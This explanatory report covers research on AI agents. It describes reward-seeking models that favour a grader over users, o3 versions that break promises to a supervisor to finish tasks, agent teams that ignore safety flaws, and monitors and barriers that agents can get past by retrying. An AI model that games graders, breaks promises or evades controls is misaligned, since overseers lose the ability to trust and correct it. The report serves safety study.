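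The agent was pursuing its assigned goal and didn't have to break out of its environment. The environment let it create accounts and contact people, but didn't adequately limit what it could do to people outside the exercise. A list of approved websites might have prevented this, but many research agents need to browse widely. On a site where anyone can propose changes to software, such a list also wouldn't distinguish harmful proposals from helpful ones, because it checks only which site the agent visits.

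### Why training may add pressure

Flaws in a grader matter more if models learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards. Developers train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do what the developer intended.

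To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues gave models false beliefs in which the grader and someone else have different preferences. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Neither style is better, so if each copy uses the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over users'.

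The team trained these beliefs into the models because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt, or recognise it as a test. The documents also had to describe two conflicting preferences, because when an earlier version described only one party's preference, models assumed the others would share it.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more often on average. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

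In another test, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor in order to finish its task. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one preferring honesty and the other a completed task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
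| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

For the later version, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high when it believed the grader rewarded finishing as when it believed the grader valued honesty. For the earlier version, they were about twice as high. However, the later version already broke the promise almost 87% of the time before reading any documents. The documents about an honest grader made it behave much better, while the others barely changed its behavior. This gives some support to the environment view, but the model's honesty seems to have depended on believing that the grader valued it.

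Training a model to cheat on tests also made it more reward-seeking. In GPT-OSS-120B, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. The trend was also stronger on some tests than others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the same method found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking.

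In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and test it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

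To see why this could happen, suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all on one task, the model can practice a trick that works only on that task up to 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, it can practice each such trick at most 100 times. But the habit of working out what the grader checks is useful on every task, so the model can still practice it up to 10,000 times.

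*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, simulates this idea with a much simpler model. Each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, and practice on one task carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward gives an early advantage and carries over at least as well as the skills for particular tasks, a greater variety of tasks makes it more likely to take over. Reasoning about reward can take over even if it is very rare at the start, but this requires more variety.

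The post warns against taking its details too seriously, because some of its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task directly does nothing to improve the reward-seeking approach. A commenter adds that arithmetic is useful on many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. By the same reasoning, varied training could strengthen good scientific habits, such as checking for leaked data, if the graders reward them.

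Developers who train research agents therefore can't rely on variety in training alone to produce good conduct. Højmark and colleagues note that if a reward-seeking model correctly guesses what each grader rewards, it scores highly everywhere and training doesn't correct its reward-seeking.

### Surroundings that improve conduct

An environment can also influence agents' choices without blocking any actions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

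The two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. The average cost would then be at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents knew both goals and had to decide which mattered more. Each team had a manager and eight programmers responsible for different parts of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for the two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so more capable models don't always make worse teams.

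Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to check the finished system for safety problems. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. This was partly because each programmer was following instructions to work on one part.

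The researchers tried several remedies. On the sepsis task, a group chat helped somewhat with two models but didn't reliably close the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't close it either, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety also failed. Results were better when the manager put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, though this worked unevenly for two of the five models. A written safety specification from the manager helped modestly on its own. Combining a safety lead with a specification was the only remedy that reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level.

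This is good evidence that a model's environment affects its behaviour, because the model stayed the same. But the aim was to match what a single agent would do, so the result doesn't show that organisation can make up for a model's poor judgment. The safer programs also cost more to use, since the task forced a trade-off between safety and cost.

The tasks involved software and consulting, but a research team could have a similar problem. If one agent prepares the data, another trains the model and a third writes the paper, each may assume that another has checked for test answers in the training data. Giving one agent that job could help. But a safety lead that can change any file has far more access than least privilege would normally allow, and could damage the evidence it is supposed to protect. A designer could instead let it block a result but not edit the data. This might not work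 as well, because the successful safety leads in Srinivasan and colleagues' study could fix the problems they found.

### When barriers fail together

Defenders of environment engineering can reply that no single barrier has to be perfect, because several imperfect ones together miss very little if they fail independently. But barriers in the same environment often have something in common, such as an administrator who set them all up or a log they all rely on, so they may fail together.

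Take three barriers that each miss 10% of harmful actions overall. Suppose a common cause defeats all three in a share s of cases, and they fail independently in the rest. If q is a barrier's chance of missing an action when the common cause is absent, then

0.1 = s + (1 − s) × q

share that all three miss = s + (1 − s) × q³

| How often the common cause occurs | Harmful actions that get past all three |
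|---|---|
| Never | 0.1% |
| In 1% of cases | 1.07% |
| In 5% of cases | 5.01% |
| In 10% of cases | 10% |

A common cause of failure in only 1% of cases makes the combination of barriers more than ten times worse. Adding two more barriers with the same weakness would barely help, because 1% of harmful actions would still get past all five, compared with 0.001% if all five were independent. Removing the common cause therefore helps much more than adding another barrier that shares it.

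A more capable agent can be a common cause of failure, because it may be better at getting past every barrier. A monitor that uses the same base model as the agent may also accept the same bad excuse for breaking a rule that the agent does.

Lu and Bengio recommend combining different kinds of controls that are at least partly independent. They suggest, for example, a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports to someone outside the agent's control loop. The agent can't write to the monitor's records, so a fault that lets it alter its own log wouldn't also stop the monitor from seeing its actions. They don't estimate how often such controls would still fail together.

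An imperfect barrier is also more useful if someone responds when it blocks an action. Suppose a barrier has a 90% chance of stopping each harmful attempt, independently of the others. An agent that tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9^20). If the software ends the run at the first blocked attempt, the chance falls to 10%, because the agent has to succeed on its first try. But if the operator restarts the agent after each blocked attempt, up to 20 runs in all, the chance is 88% again, so someone has to find out why the agent hit the barrier before letting it continue.
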